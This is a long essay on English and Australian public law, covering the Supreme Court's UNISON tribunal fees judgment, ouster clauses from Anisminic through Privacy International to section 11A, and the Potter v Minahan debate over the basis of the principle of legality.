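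Claims fell by 66–70% and stayed down. In its January 2017 review, the Ministry of Justice estimated that an improving economy would have reduced single claims by about 8%, and it attributed the "sharp, substantial and sustained" fall to the fees.

The fees achieved little. The government had expected to recover about a third of the tribunals' costs, but it recovered 17% in 2014/15 and 19% in 2015/16, or 13% in each year after allowing for remission. Ministers had also hoped to discourage weak claims, but the proportion of claims that succeeded fell. The fees did not lead more cases to settle through Acas, the public body that conciliates in employment disputes, which settled 33% of claims in the year before the fees and 31% in 2015/16.

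### Unable to pay or unwilling to pay

The trade union UNISON challenged the order and lost in three hearings before it reached the Supreme Court. The judges in the later two accepted that the fees had put off a great many people, but wanted proof that some of those people could not have paid. In the second case, the court had no evidence that any individual had claimed to be unable to pay, as IRLR's *R (on the application of Unison) v Lord Chancellor (No.2)* (2015) shows. The Court of Appeal thought it possible that everyone who stayed away could realistically have afforded the fee and had chosen to spend the money on something else.

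In *Witham*, the claimant swore that he could not pay and the court saw no reason to doubt him, so this difficulty did not arise. UNISON had only statistics, surveys and hypothetical households, so the Supreme Court had to decide how much such evidence could prove.

### Why access matters to people who never sue

Lord Reed gave the main judgment in July 2017, and the other six judges agreed with it. Before turning to the figures, he disputed the assumption in the government's impact assessment that the tribunals benefited only the people who used them and those who provided them. On that assumption, a fee that drove users away would not harm the rest of society.

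Lord Reed called this view "demonstrably untenable". One reason is that individual cases make law for everyone. In 1932 Mrs Donoghue won an appeal that established a manufacturer's duty to take care for consumers' safety, and consumers have benefited from it ever since. The Lord Chancellor's own written argument relied on more than 60 cases, and someone had to bring each of them.

Claims also matter when they settle no new point of law. An employer who knows that an underpaid worker can go to a tribunal has a reason to pay correctly, and to negotiate honestly if a dispute arises. An employer who knows that workers cannot afford to claim has less reason to do either for anyone in the workforce, including people who never think about tribunals. According to commentators cited in the ministry's review, some employers held back from negotiating after 2013 to see whether the claimant would pay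 the fee.

Lord Reed tied the right of access to the courts to Parliament's own authority. Parliament creates employment rights because it wants employers to respect them, and without access to courts its laws may become "a dead letter". The judges were therefore protecting Acts of Parliament from a minister's order, which is the reverse of the usual complaint that judges override democratic decisions. Lord Reed's argument is also a more persuasive basis for the right than Laws's suggestion in *Witham* that such rights are "logically prior" to the democratic process, because a reader can accept it without believing that the common law ranks above politics.

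### A real risk, judged by what people do

Lord Reed held that the order would be ultra vires if it created "a real risk that persons will effectively be prevented from having access to justice". He took the idea of a real risk from a 2008 case about the fees that local councils pay when they apply to take children into care. The judges in that case upheld an increase in the fees but insisted on looking at their effect "in the real world", as New Law Journal's *Law Reports* (2008) notes. Under Lord Reed's test, UNISON did not have to identify a worker whom the fees had stopped from bringing a claim.

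Lord Reed thought that the fall in claims was itself good evidence that some people could not afford the fees. People usually go to an employment tribunal because an employer has sacked them or withheld their pay, so a collapse in claims suggests more than a change in preferences. The ministry's review also estimated that around 8,000 of the 83,000 people who had taken a dispute to Acas in 2014/15 gave up because they could not afford the fees. The ministry suggested that these people might have meant only that they would have to cut other spending, but Lord Reed saw no obvious reason to disbelieve them.

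The size of the fall in claims cannot show how many people were unable to pay the fees, and claimants must have cared little about some of the claims they did not bring. But the Lord Chancellor's argument required this to be true of every missing claim, which is hard to believe when claims fell by two thirds.

The remaining dispute was about what "afford" means. UNISON described a couple who both worked full time on the minimum wage and had two children. Their income after tax, including benefits, was £2,866 a month. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a charity that studies poverty, put the minimum for an acceptable standard of living at £3,097, so they were £231 short before paying any fee. The Lord Chancellor replied that they could save £593 a month by spending nothing on clothes, personal goods, social activities or alcohol, and could therefore pay £390 in about a month. A single mother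 in another example would have needed two months to save for a type A claim and three and a half months for a type B claim, when the usual time limit for claiming was three months.

Lord Reed answered that a family which puts off buying children's clothes still has to buy them later. More importantly, he held that a fee is affordable only if people can reasonably afford it, and that a household on a low or middle income should not have to give up ordinary spending for weeks or months to enforce its legal rights. This is the part of the judgment most open to attack, because "reasonably" depends on what standard of living is acceptable, and ministers and judges may disagree about that. But the Lord Chancellor's alternative would have allowed almost any fee that a family could eventually save up for.

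### The sums for a £500 claim

A fee can also deter people who can afford it from bringing a claim, if paying it makes no sense. Suppose a worker is owed £500 in wages and has enough in the bank to pay the £390 fee. If she wins, the tribunal will normally order the employer to refund the fee, so she should receive £890. But government research from just before the fees began found that, even after enforcement action, only 49% of successful claimants received their full award, while 16% received part of it and 35% received nothing.

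If part payment means half, a worker who wins will receive £507 on average (49% of £890 plus 16% of £445). Her prospects then depend on how likely she is to win:

| Chance of winning | Average result with no fee | Average result after paying £390 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | £285 gain | £117 gain |
| 80% | £228 gain | £16 gain |
| 60% | £171 gain | £86 loss |

The claimant needs about a 77% chance of winning to break even. Few workers can be that confident, since legal aid rarely covers employment disputes and the employer often holds the relevant documents. If she wins and the employer never pays, she ends up £390 worse off than if she had not brought the claim.

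Lord Reed used the same £500 example and concluded that "no sensible person" would claim unless virtually certain of winning and being paid. He described £500 as the median award for unpaid wages, but in the survey figures he had set out earlier, the median was £900 and a quarter of awards were below £500. For a £900 claim, the break-even chance falls to about 53%, so his conclusion holds fully only for smaller claims. It is strongest for claims that carry no compensation, such as that of a worker on a fixed-term contract who had to pay £1,200 to get a hearing when seeking a declaration that she was a permanent employee.

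The pattern of awards suggests that people did reason this way. Before the fees, 34% of successful race discrimination claims led to awards of less than £3,000. By 2015/16 only 8% did, because workers with small claims had largely stopped bringing them.

### How a power without a limit can still run out

Section 42 set no maximum fee and did not mention what claimants could afford, so read literally it authorised a fee of £1,200. Without reading a maximum into the section, Lord Reed held that a power to charge people for using a tribunal does not include a power to stop them from using it, because section 42 had no words authorising that. The Lord Chancellor accepted this point, which Laws J had needed to establish in *Witham*, and the parties were arguing about the facts. Public Law for Everyone's *Unison in the Supreme Court* (2017) treats the case as one of statutory construction heavily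 shaped by constitutional principle.

Whether a fee is lawful therefore depends on its effects. A £390 fee might be lawful for a large commercial claim, or under a generous remission scheme, but unlawful for a wage claim with no such scheme. A test based on effects suits the right of access to court because officials can defeat that right without ever mentioning it, but it gives them less guidance than a fixed maximum fee would.

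Lord Reed added a second limit, drawn from *Leech* and *Daly*. Even if people can still bring claims despite a fee, the fee must restrict access to justice no more than its purpose requires. Lord Reed rejected the government's assumption that higher fees would always raise more money, because a price that drives away enough customers reduces revenue. Ministers had not shown that lower fees would have raised less, so they had not shown that fees at this level were necessary.

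UNISON also relied on an older rule that a minister may not use a power in one Act to cut down specific rights given by another. Lord Reed thought the rule added nothing here, since a right that nobody can afford to enforce is worthless in practice. The rule does help explain why *Lightfoot* was decided differently, because the right to petition for bankruptcy and the power to demand a deposit came from the same Act. An attempt to use the rule against the fee for registering a child as a British citizen failed in 2022.

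As with the standing order in *Simms*, only an Act could have given ministers the power to impose these fees. Approval by both Houses was not enough, although they had debated the order in draft, which is more scrutiny than most delegated legislation gets. Members had also voted on the basis of a forecast that most claimants would receive remission. They would have faced the "political cost" that Lord Hoffmann described only if ministers had asked them for a power to set fees that some workers could not pay.

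Finally, the Lord Chancellor argued that because most of the evidence had emerged after 2013, the court should declare only that he should have withdrawn the order later. Lord Reed refused because the order had obstructed access to justice from the day it was made and so had never been lawful. The court quashed it. This is demanding for a minister, who has to act before the statistics exist, but the Lord Chancellor did have some warning. Government research published in 2010 had found that low-paid workers and people with wage claims were among those most likely to be influenced by a £250 fee.

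### Tribunal fees since 2017

Tribunals began telling claimants within hours that they no longer had to pay. UNISON predicted that the government would have to refund more than £27 million, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Union wins Supreme Court battle over imposition of fees in employment tribunals*. Ministers did not ask Parliament for an Act expressly authorising the old fees. In January 2024 a Conservative government proposed a much smaller charge of £55, but lost office that July without introducing the charge. The Labour government that followed ruled out fees in autumn 2025.

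Claimants in 2026 face long delays instead of fees. In September, Young (2026), in *Employment tribunal backlog hits record 70,000 single claims*, reported that new claims had risen by 28% while the number the tribunals completed had fallen by 6%. Some hearings now stretch into 2029, according to Employment Law & Settlement Agreement Solicitors' *Employment Tribunal Backlog Reaches Record High* (2026). The Supreme Court could use the principle of legality to remove a fee that a minister had imposed, but courts cannot use it to hire more judges. Mark Elliott had argued in *Access to Justice* (2022), an article for the Cambridge University Law Society, that the right means little when governments do not fund it.

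## Clauses that shut out the courts, from Anisminic to Privacy International

The Acts behind the fees in *Witham* and *UNISON* did not mention keeping anyone out of court, so the judges could hold that Parliament had never authorised it. That is harder to hold about an ouster clause, whose purpose is to stop courts from reviewing a decision. If the principle of legality only required Parliament to acknowledge what it was doing, most ouster clauses would satisfy it, but English judges have resisted them since at least the 17th century.

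In the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Privacy International) v Investigatory Powers Tribunal* (2019), the leading modern case on clauses that shut out the courts, Lord Carnwath gave an example from 1841. Magistrates had voted 11 to eight in a dispute over a local tax, and three of the 11 were partners in a company whose property the tax affected. A statute barred anyone from moving such a case to the royal courts by any "writ or process whatsoever". The judges still upheld the challenge, and Lord Denman said that the statute "cannot affect our right and duty to see justice executed".

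In 1910 Lord Justice Farwell gave a less defiant reason for declining to apply an ouster clause. Parliament gives a tribunal limited powers, but those powers are not really limited if the tribunal has the last word on where the limits lie. On this argument, judges who decline to apply the clause are enforcing the rest of the Act.

### The Sinai mine

Anisminic, a British company, owned a manganese mine in Egypt that it valued at over £4 million. Egypt seized the mine during the Suez crisis of 1956 and sold it to a state organisation called TEDO. Anisminic urged its customers not to buy ore from TEDO, and in 1957 TEDO paid the company £500,000 for its whole Egyptian business. In 1959 Egypt paid the British government £27.5 million to settle British claims. The Foreign Compensation Commission, a statutory body of lawyers, had to share out the money under rules in an Order in Council, a form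 of delegated legislation.

One rule required both the original owner and "any person who became successor in title" to be British. The Commission decided that TEDO was Anisminic's successor and rejected the main claim because TEDO was Egyptian. Anisminic argued that the words about successors applied only when someone else had taken over the owner's claim, for example by inheriting it, and that it was the original owner claiming for itself.

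Before any court could consider that point, the company had to overcome section 4(4) of the Foreign Compensation Act 1950, under which a determination by the Commission "shall not be called in question in any court of law". The Commission argued that these plain words had only one meaning.

Lord Reid, who gave the leading speech in the House of Lords in *Anisminic Ltd v Foreign Compensation Commission* (1968), answered with the example of a statute that lets a qualified official make orders and forbids courts to question them. If somebody produced a forged order, a court could still say that it was worthless, because the clause protects only orders and a forgery is not one. Lord Reid read section 4(4) in the same way, as protecting real determinations but not purported ones that had no legal existence. Where an ouster clause could reasonably have two meanings, courts had long chosen the one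 that preserved their jurisdiction.

An honest decision by a panel of lawyers is different from a forgery, so Lord Reid needed a further argument. He held that a tribunal entitled to hear a case can still reach a decision that is a nullity, meaning that it has no legal effect. This could happen, for example, if the tribunal acted in bad faith, denied someone a fair hearing, or decided a question it had not been given. In his view, the rules did not require an original owner to prove anything about successors, so the Commission had rejected the claim on a ground that it had "no right to take into account". Section 4(4) therefore did not protect its decision.

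The further step is the weakest part of the argument. Lord Reid insisted that a tribunal which keeps to its proper question is free to answer it wrongly, but a lawyer can redescribe almost any legal mistake as an answer to the wrong question. Lord Morris dissented because he thought the Commission had simply interpreted its rules, as Parliament had asked it to. He observed that the Act forbade anyone to call the determination in question, and that the company's lawyers had "done nothing else" for many days.

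According to Administrative Law Matters' *Teaching Anisminic in a Foreign Language*, the judges called the determination a nullity to avoid giving effect to the ouster clause. They wanted to protect the citizen's access to the High Court and that court's ability to hold public bodies to the general law. The Supreme Court later protected the same right of access in *UNISON*, but in *Anisminic* Parliament had addressed that right directly.

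Parliament responded quickly with the Foreign Compensation Act 1969, which gave claimants an appeal on points of law. It otherwise barred challenges to anything that purported to be a determination, unless the complaint was a breach of natural justice (the common law's basic rules of fair procedure). The courts extended Lord Reid's reasoning. In *O'Reilly v Mackman* (1982), Lord Diplock treated every tribunal that mistakes the law as having asked the wrong question. After that, a clause worded like section 4(4) did not protect a decision from challenge for legal error.

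### The words in brackets

In 1985 Parliament created a tribunal to hear complaints about the interception of letters and phone calls, with a stronger clause shutting out the courts. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 kept almost the same wording when it replaced that tribunal with the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance and the intelligence services. Under section 67(8), nobody could appeal against the tribunal's decisions "(including decisions as to whether they have jurisdiction)" or question them in any court.

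Privacy International, a campaigning charity, complained to the tribunal that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, was hacking computers unlawfully. Ministers could issue warrants for "specified" action against "specified" property, and the charity argued that this did not allow a warrant for a class of property. It relied on common law judges' hostility to general warrants, which goes back to *Entick v Carrington*. The tribunal thought 18th-century attitudes were no help in interpreting a modern national security power. It held that a warrant could cover a class of property if people could tell objectively what fell within it.

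The charity asked the High Court to review that ruling, but the High Court and the Court of Appeal held that section 67(8) prevented this. Lord Sales, then a Court of Appeal judge, reasoned that the words in brackets were meant to cover the possibility that the tribunal would get its own powers wrong, so *Anisminic*'s distinction between real and purported decisions could not apply.

The Supreme Court disagreed in May 2019 by four votes to three. Lord Carnwath, with Lady Hale and Lord Kerr, applied *Anisminic* to the words in brackets as well as to the rest of the clause. He reasoned that if a legal mistake makes a decision a nullity, the same is true of a decision about jurisdiction, so the words in brackets protect only legally valid decisions about jurisdiction. In any case, he said, the ruling on hacking warrants was not about the tribunal's jurisdiction. He thought the bracketed words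 might cover disputes of fact on which jurisdiction depended, but that it did not matter if they were redundant. Drafters had known since *O'Reilly* that courts treated legally mistaken decisions as nullities. They could have written "purported" decisions, and only "the most clear and explicit words" could exclude the courts. Lord Lloyd-Jones agreed for similar reasons.

Lord Carnwath also worried that a tribunal that nobody could correct would develop its own "local law". The ordinary courts also decide claims that hacking without a valid warrant was a tort or a breach of the Human Rights Act, and they might interpret "specified property" differently from the tribunal.

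He said the demand for clear words applied the principle of legality, and quoted Lord Hoffmann's remark in *Simms* about political cost. The principle fits imperfectly here, because a member of Parliament who read section 67(8) would have understood that people could not take the tribunal's decisions to court. Adding the word "purported" would have made the clause much clearer to a lawyer but very little clearer to that member.

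Lord Carnwath's best evidence on this point was an asylum bill of 2003. The government proposed to stop courts from considering whether an asylum tribunal's "purported determination" was a nullity because of lack of jurisdiction, irregularity, error of law, breach of natural justice or "any other matter". The clause set out its consequences in full, and it met such strong opposition inside and outside Parliament that the government withdrew it. Exact wording can therefore make a clause harder to pass, at least when it lists what people will lose.

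### Lord Sumption and Lord Wilson

Lord Sumption, with Lord Reed, thought that section 67(8) barred only challenges to the merits of the tribunal's decisions, including its interpretation of the law. Courts could still step in if the tribunal lacked proper members, showed bias or took on a dispute that Parliament had not given it. He relied on the fact that a senior judge presides over the tribunal, which applies the same principles as the High Court does in judicial review, under special procedures that protect secret material. Parliament had moved review of the intelligence services to another judicial body, and he did not consider this contrary to the rule of law.

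Lord Sumption accepted that *Simms* required clear words, but he thought how clear they had to be should depend on how anomalous the result would be. Excluding all judicial scrutiny would need very elaborate language. Words giving one set of judges the final say instead of another could be less clear, because the presumption does not exist to protect the High Court in a "turf war".

In a separate dissent, Lord Wilson found both Lord Carnwath's and Lord Sumption's readings too strained. Lord Carnwath held that the clause excluded review only of legally valid decisions, which Lord Wilson said "seems to me to make no sense". He thought Lord Sumption's reading had the odd result that the word "jurisdiction" did not cover jurisdiction in its ordinary sense. Lord Wilson thought the drafters had meant to exclude all review, and he cited a commentary from when the 1985 Act was new, in which Professor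 David Foulkes expected the clause to make the tribunal's decisions "wholly judge-proof". He said the House of Lords in *Anisminic* had strained the meaning of words to hide its real reasons and had left 50 years of confusion.

Lord Wilson gives the most convincing account of what the drafters wanted. Lord Carnwath partly conceded this when he accepted that they may well have thought their wording sufficient. The majority's answer must be that an intention readers can infer is not enough when Parliament could have stated it more explicitly. This rule is stricter than the one in *Morgan Grenfell*, which allowed a necessary implication to override a right. Lord Lloyd-Jones said expressly that Parliament cannot remove the High Court's power of review by implication.

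The outcome mattered more for Privacy International than for later complainants, because Parliament had already created a right of appeal from the tribunal on points of law, which took effect on 31 December 2018. The charity's case went back to the High Court, which held in January 2021 that the power did not authorise general warrants, so the tribunal had been wrong about the law. On Lord Sumption and Lord Wilson's reading, no British court could have corrected the mistake in that case.

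### Could some ouster clauses never bind?

After interpreting section 67(8), Lord Carnwath considered whether Parliament could exclude review at all. He saw "a strong case for holding" that courts cannot give binding effect to a clause that wholly excludes the High Court's power to review a tribunal for excess of jurisdiction, abuse of jurisdiction or error of law. On this view, the courts would decide how far to uphold the clause and how much scrutiny the rule of law required, whatever words Parliament used. They could accept modest restrictions, such as the six-week time limit for challenging planning decisions.

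That would go further than the principle of legality, because even clear words would not be enough to shut out the courts. Lord Carnwath argued that this was consistent with parliamentary sovereignty, drawing on reasoning Lord Justice Laws had set out in an earlier case. They reasoned that if ministers or officials had the last word on what a statute means, they could rewrite their own powers, so Parliament's laws need an independent judge to make them effective.

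Lord Sumption partly accepted this argument, because he thought Parliament must want somebody to enforce the limits it sets on a tribunal. But he thought Parliament could, in theory, create a tribunal with no limits by using a sufficiently clear and all-embracing clause, though that would be "a strange thing for Parliament to intend". If it could not, judges would be treating their own decisions as a higher law than statute. Lord Wilson objected that Lord Carnwath's test offered no firm criterion for predicting the result. He thought that every legal system needs a point at which argument stops, and that Parliament could choose that point for ordinary errors of law. But he saw "much to be said" for Lord Carnwath's position where a tribunal exceeds its jurisdiction in the proper sense.

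Only three of the seven judges joined in the suggestion, and the case did not depend on it. Lord Lloyd-Jones expressed no view. Daly (2019) concluded in *Of Clarity and Context*, written on the day of the judgment, that the court had definitively settled only that the tribunal was open to review for error of law.

### Section 11A and the word "purported"

The next clause concerned the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from the First-tier Tribunal on subjects such as immigration, tax and social security. A person who loses in the First-tier Tribunal needs permission to appeal, and cannot appeal further if the Upper Tribunal refuses permission. In *Cart* (2011) the Supreme Court allowed judicial review of such refusals where the case raised an important point of principle or practice, or there was some other compelling reason to hear it, as UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* explains.

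The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 reversed *Cart* by inserting section 11A into the Tribunals, Courts and Enforcement Act 2007. The drafter had plainly studied the earlier cases:

| Reasoning in earlier cases | Wording in section 11A |
|---|---|
| A tribunal that makes a legal error exceeds its powers | The tribunal does not exceed its powers "by reason of any error made in reaching the decision" |
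| A clause about "decisions" does not protect a nullity | "Decision" includes "any purported decision" |
| General words do not exclude judicial review | The High Court's "supervisory jurisdiction does not extend to" the decision |

Section 11A also has exceptions. The High Court can still intervene if the Upper Tribunal had no valid application before it, lacked the proper members, acted in bad faith, or committed a fundamental breach of natural justice. Murray (2023), in *Reconsidering Ouster Clauses*, explains that the wording rules out the usual *Anisminic* reading and preserves review only for jurisdictional errors in the narrow older sense and for grave misconduct or unfairness. Lord Sumption had drawn a similar line in *Privacy International*.

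The first case on section 11A was *Oceana* (2023). A woman from the Philippines who wanted to stay in the UK said that the First-tier Tribunal had wrongly recorded her oral evidence. Both tribunals checked the recording and refused permission to appeal. The High Court then let her start a judicial review because everyone involved had overlooked section 11A, according to *A failed attempt to resurrect Cart judicial reviews* (Lewis, 2023). When the oversight emerged, her lawyers argued that the common law allowed judges to disregard even a clear ouster. Mr Justice Saini rejected this "ambitious submission". The case note *Cart revisited* records that he held that the rule of law makes courts the authoritative interpreters of ouster clauses, but also requires them to yield when Parliament has made its meaning clear.

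The Supreme Court was blunter in July 2024, in *R (on the application of LA (Albania)) v Upper Tribunal*. It thought it "hopeless" to argue that section 11A was ineffective, since the language "could hardly be clearer", and equally hopeless to argue that Parliament had no power to enact it. Lord Carnwath's suggestion did not help the claimant because it concerned a total ouster, and section 11A is only a partial one. The judges were Lord Reed, who had dissented in *Privacy International*, Lord Sales, whose judgment the majority had overturned in that case, and Lady Rose. Their reasons are short because they were deciding a written application for permission to appeal, but those reasons rule out another challenge to section 11A.

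Claimants now have to rely on the exceptions. In 2025 the Court of Appeal ruled on the scope of the natural justice exception, in a judgment that the Administrative Court Blog's *Clarifying the scope of the natural justice exception* (2025) describes as important.

The lawyer Nick Wrightson warned in the New Law Journal that *Oceana* was "proof of concept" for this kind of clause, and that the Illegal Migration Act 2023 already contained very similar ones. The Safety of Rwanda Act 2024 went further by requiring courts to treat Rwanda as a safe country for asylum seekers. Carter, in *Rwanda Act*, thought this took the courts into "unprecedented territory". In 2025, under a new government, Parliament repealed the Rwanda Act and most of the Illegal Migration Act before the Supreme Court had ruled on either set of restrictions.

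### Australia's constitutional guarantee

Australian judges have used the *Anisminic* technique under a written constitution. In *Plaintiff S157/2002 v Commonwealth* (2003), an asylum seeker wanted to argue that a tribunal had refused him a visa without a fair hearing. Section 474 of the Migration Act 1958 made such decisions final and barred every court from reviewing them, but it applied only to decisions made "under this Act". The High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, held that a decision involving jurisdictional error is not made under the Act, so the clause did not protect it.

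That reasoning resembles Lord Reid's, but the Australian judges had a further reason to read section 474 narrowly. Section 75(v) of the Constitution gives the High Court power to hear claims for certain orders against officers of the Commonwealth, and Parliament cannot take that power away. Section 474 would have been invalid on the government's reading, so the narrow reading saved it from being struck down.

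The Australian Parliament amended the time limit for challenging migration decisions so that it expressly covered "purported" decisions. In *Bodruddaza* (2007) the High Court struck the time limit down because it conflicted with section 75(v). Similar wording succeeded in Britain in 2024 because Britain has no higher law for it to conflict with.

The Australian guarantee is firmer than the British presumption but narrower. As Lord Carnwath noted in *Privacy International*, the High Court of Australia has declined to treat every error of law as jurisdictional, so a legislature there may still protect some legally mistaken decisions from review. Canada's Supreme Court went further in July 2026, ruling 9–0 that legislatures cannot stop courts from reviewing the legality of administrative decisions (Schmitz, 2026, *Privative clause struck down; judicial review for 'legality' is constitutionally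 guaranteed*).

### How clear is clear enough?

*LA (Albania)* shows that a clause can be clear enough to exclude some judicial review in Britain. It is unclear how much the clause's success owes to its wording, because section 11A also leaves bad faith and gross unfairness open to review and takes effect only after judges in two tribunals have refused permission to appeal. Parliament was asking the courts to give up much less power than the Commission did in *Anisminic*.

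A clause worded like the one in the 2003 bill, with no exceptions and no appeal to another independent court, would be a harder case. It would rule out every narrower reading, so judges could not use the principle of legality to limit it. They would have to apply the clause or hold, as Lord Carnwath suggested, that it was beyond Parliament's power. They did not face that choice in 2003 because of opposition to the bill.

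## Potter v Minahan and the Australian dispute over what the principle rests on

In *Privacy International*, four judges held that an ouster clause did not exclude judicial review, although its drafters had probably meant it to. The decision is hard to defend if the principle of legality is a method of finding out what Parliament intended, rather than a protection for certain values whatever Parliament intended. Australian judges and scholars have argued at length about these two accounts, usually starting with *Potter v Minahan*, in which officials tried to keep a man out of Australia, where he was born.

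### A dictation test for James Minahan

James Minahan was born in Melbourne in 1876 to Winifred Minahan, who was 17, and Teung Ming, a Chinese man with a share in a country store. When James was five, his father took him to live in a village in China. Teung Ming kept an official copy of the birth record so that his son could return. James studied for a Chinese degree but failed the examination three times. He sailed back to Victoria in 1908 after 26 years away, speaking no English.

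The Immigration Restriction Act 1901, a central part of the White Australia policy, prohibited the immigration of anyone who failed a dictation test, which required writing down at least fifty words that an officer read aloud in a prescribed language. A customs officer read Minahan a passage in English and asked whether he could write it. Minahan said through an interpreter that he could not, and the police charged him with being a prohibited immigrant. A magistrate dismissed the charge because Minahan was not an "immigrant". The federal government then appealed, as Bagnall recounts in *Potter v. Minahan* (2018).

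In *Potter v Minahan* (1908), all five judges of the High Court of Australia found for Minahan, but they disagreed about why. Isaacs and Higgins thought that he was an immigrant and won only because the officer had not dictated the test passage to him, having read it for him to consider rather than write down. Griffith, Barton and O'Connor held that a man who returns to a home he has never given up is not immigrating.

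Griffith and Barton relied mainly on the ordinary meaning of "immigrant". O'Connor did too, but he also applied a rule of interpretation. The government's lawyer had argued that the word covered everyone who entered Australia, which would have included an Australian coming home from a month in New Zealand. O'Connor replied that a court must assume Parliament did not mean to stop Australian-born members of the community from coming home, unless it had said so expressly or by necessary implication. He quoted a textbook, *Maxwell on Statutes*, which called it "in the last degree improbable" that a legislature would infringe rights or overthrow fundamental principles without expressing its intention with "irresistible clearness".

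This passage is now the most famous part of the case, but Minahan did not need it to win. O'Connor agreed that the officer had not given the test properly, and said the court could have dismissed the appeal on that ground alone. The ordinary meaning of "immigrant" also favoured Minahan, so the presumption only stopped the government from reading the word more broadly. In *Simms*, by contrast, Lord Steyn used the presumption to read a text more narrowly than its ordinary meaning.

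The phrase "irresistible clearness" was already a century old. Maxwell's footnote cites *United States v Fisher* (1805), in which Chief Justice Marshall gave the judgment of the US Supreme Court. A federal statute let the government collect its debts from insolvent people ahead of other creditors, who argued that the statute applied only to debtors who had handled public money. Marshall ruled for the government, although he wrote that when a law infringes rights or departs from the general system of laws, the legislative intention "must be expressed with irresistible clearness".

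Marshall's sentence stated a requirement, which the textbook turned into a statement about how legislatures usually behave by adding the claim about improbability. O'Connor's quotation therefore provides some basis for both accounts.

### Prediction or protection

The Australian barrister Brendan Lim set out the two accounts in an influential article, *The Normativity of the Principle of Legality* (2013). The principle could be a prediction that Parliament does not intend to take away rights unless it says so clearly. Courts should give statutes the meaning Parliament intended, so they should read unclear words as leaving rights intact. Alternatively, the principle could be a constitutional norm, under which courts attribute to Parliament an intention to respect rights because doing so serves some value, even if the actual legislators intended the opposite. Lord Hoffmann's argument from political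 cost is of this second kind.

Lim argues that Australian law began with the prediction and moved towards the norm during the 20th century, as governments regulated much more of life by statute. In *Malika Holdings v Stretton* (2001), a dispute over customs duty, Justice McHugh observed that nearly every session of Parliament produced laws infringing people's existing rights, and concluded that O'Connor's rule was "fast becoming, if it is not already, an interpretative fiction".

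Some judges responded by keeping the prediction but confining it to fundamental rights, reasoning that even a busy legislature seldom means to override those. Others stopped treating the principle as a prediction.

Chief Justice Gleeson took a middle position in *Electrolux Home Products v Australian Workers' Union* (2004), a case about industrial action. He said that the presumption was more than a "common sense guide" to what a democratic Parliament had probably intended. It was "a working hypothesis" known to both Parliament and the courts. Drafters know that courts will read general words as leaving rights intact, so when a statute doesn't mention a right, a court can fairly infer that the drafters did not mean to affect it.

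The working hypothesis explains why drafters can rely on the rule, but not why courts should have adopted it. Drafters could just as easily have learned a rule that general words always override rights. Gleeson preferred the existing rule because it is "an aspect of the rule of law", which is a claim about values. In *Al-Kateb v Godwin*, decided the same year, he said that the presumption was "not a factual prediction".

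### Did the early judges care what Parliament intended?

In *The Constitutional Principle of Legality*, Blaker (2022) disputes Lim's history, arguing that the Australian rule was never a prediction and that scholars have based their account of its origins on one paragraph by one judge. In the 67 years after *Potter*, members of the High Court quoted O'Connor's sentence only once, in 1915, to interpret a provision of the Constitution. No majority of the court endorsed it until *Bropho v Western Australia* in 1990.

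According to Blaker, the early judges were protecting "the liberty of the subject", a constitutional idea inherited from Victorian Britain. This meant the area of individual freedom that no part of the state, including an elected Parliament, could properly invade. Parliament could still do so with clear words, but British judges openly called themselves jealous of this liberty and did not pretend that legislators were too.

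*Nolan v Clifford* (1904) is the best evidence that judges applying the principle were not trying to predict what legislators wanted, because Chief Justice Griffith decided against his own best guess. A New South Wales statute let the police arrest people without a warrant if they reasonably suspected them of "any such crime", and the words before that phrase covered minor offences as well as serious ones. Griffith admitted that if he were free to guess what the drafter or the legislature had wanted, he would say they meant to include minor offences. He nevertheless held that the power covered only crimes punishable by death or penal servitude, because a court should not find so large a change in the law of liberty unless the intention to make it was plain.

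The case does not fully support Blaker's argument. Griffith still looked for a "plain intention", and Barton, who agreed with him, asked what Parliament "meant by what it has said". Both judges refused to speculate about what the drafter had in mind, but a judge who refuses to do so can still think the task is to find the intention expressed in the text.

Lim records that in 1898, at the convention that drafted the Australian Constitution, O'Connor argued for written guarantees of rights because a legislature might "commit an injustice". Yet ten years later he endorsed a textbook's statement that legislatures were most unlikely to infringe rights by accident or stealth. Lim answers that the reasons judges publish matter more than their private beliefs. That is fair up to a point, but Blaker has shown that O'Connor's published reason had little influence for most of the twentieth century.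 This criticism weakens Lim's chronology more than his description of the two accounts.

### French and Sales

In 2019 two senior judges took opposite sides in the same volume of the *Statute Law Review*. Robert French, Chief Justice of Australia from 2008 to 2017, had joined a 2011 judgment that called the search for a legislature's actual intention "a fiction which serves no useful purpose". In *The Principle of Legality and Legislative Intention*, French (2019) argues that when a statute's text, context and purpose leave more than one meaning open, the judge has to choose, and that the choice is "primarily volitional", or an act of will. He says judges who then claim that Parliament intended the result are only declaring their choice legitimate. He also thinks that a presumption that legislators mean to respect common law rights is at odds with what modern legislatures do. For French,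 the principle of legality guides the choice towards protecting rights and "properly stands alone", without any presumed intention to support it.

Lord Sales thinks this leaves judges without a limit. That November he developed his article into a lecture, *In Defence of Legislative Intention* (Sales, 2019), in which he concedes that Parliament is not a person and that nobody reads legislators' diaries to find out what an Act means. But he points out that "the people" in a democracy is a fiction of the same kind. He borrows the philosopher John Gardner's comparison with an orchestra, in which each musician plays one instrument but only the orchestra plays the symphony. Parliament likewise, he argues, acts as a body, for reasons, to change the law in particular ways.

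Lord Sales argues that legislators take for granted shared commitments such as free speech and fair treatment by officials. A government preparing a bill concentrates on practical goals and may lose sight of these commitments, so courts perform a "checking or editorial function". In his view, judges may rely on rights only if there is evidence in constitutional tradition and political practice that parliamentarians accepted them, not merely because "a group of judges think them a good idea". In 2025 he developed this into stricter conditions, which Mark Elliott has criticised.

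Lord Sales's theory is more careful than the one McHugh attacked. He attributes to Parliament a standing commitment that it can set aside at any time by saying so, and does not rely on how legislators would have voted on a particular question if asked.

### A statute meant to remove a fair hearing

In many cases the two accounts give the same answer, because Parliament probably never thought about the right. They give different answers when everyone knows that Parliament set out to curtail the right. Lim's example is *Saeed v Minister for Immigration and Citizenship* (2010).

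In 2001 the High Court held that Australia's Migration Act was not clear enough to exclude natural justice. Parliament responded with the Migration Legislation Amendment (Procedural Fairness) Act 2002. The minister's speech and the bill's explanatory memorandum said plainly that the bill would replace the common law rules with a statutory code. But the new section made the code exhaustive only "in relation to the matters it deals with". The code required officials to show adverse information to people applying for visas that they could obtain inside Australia, but not to people who had to apply from abroad.

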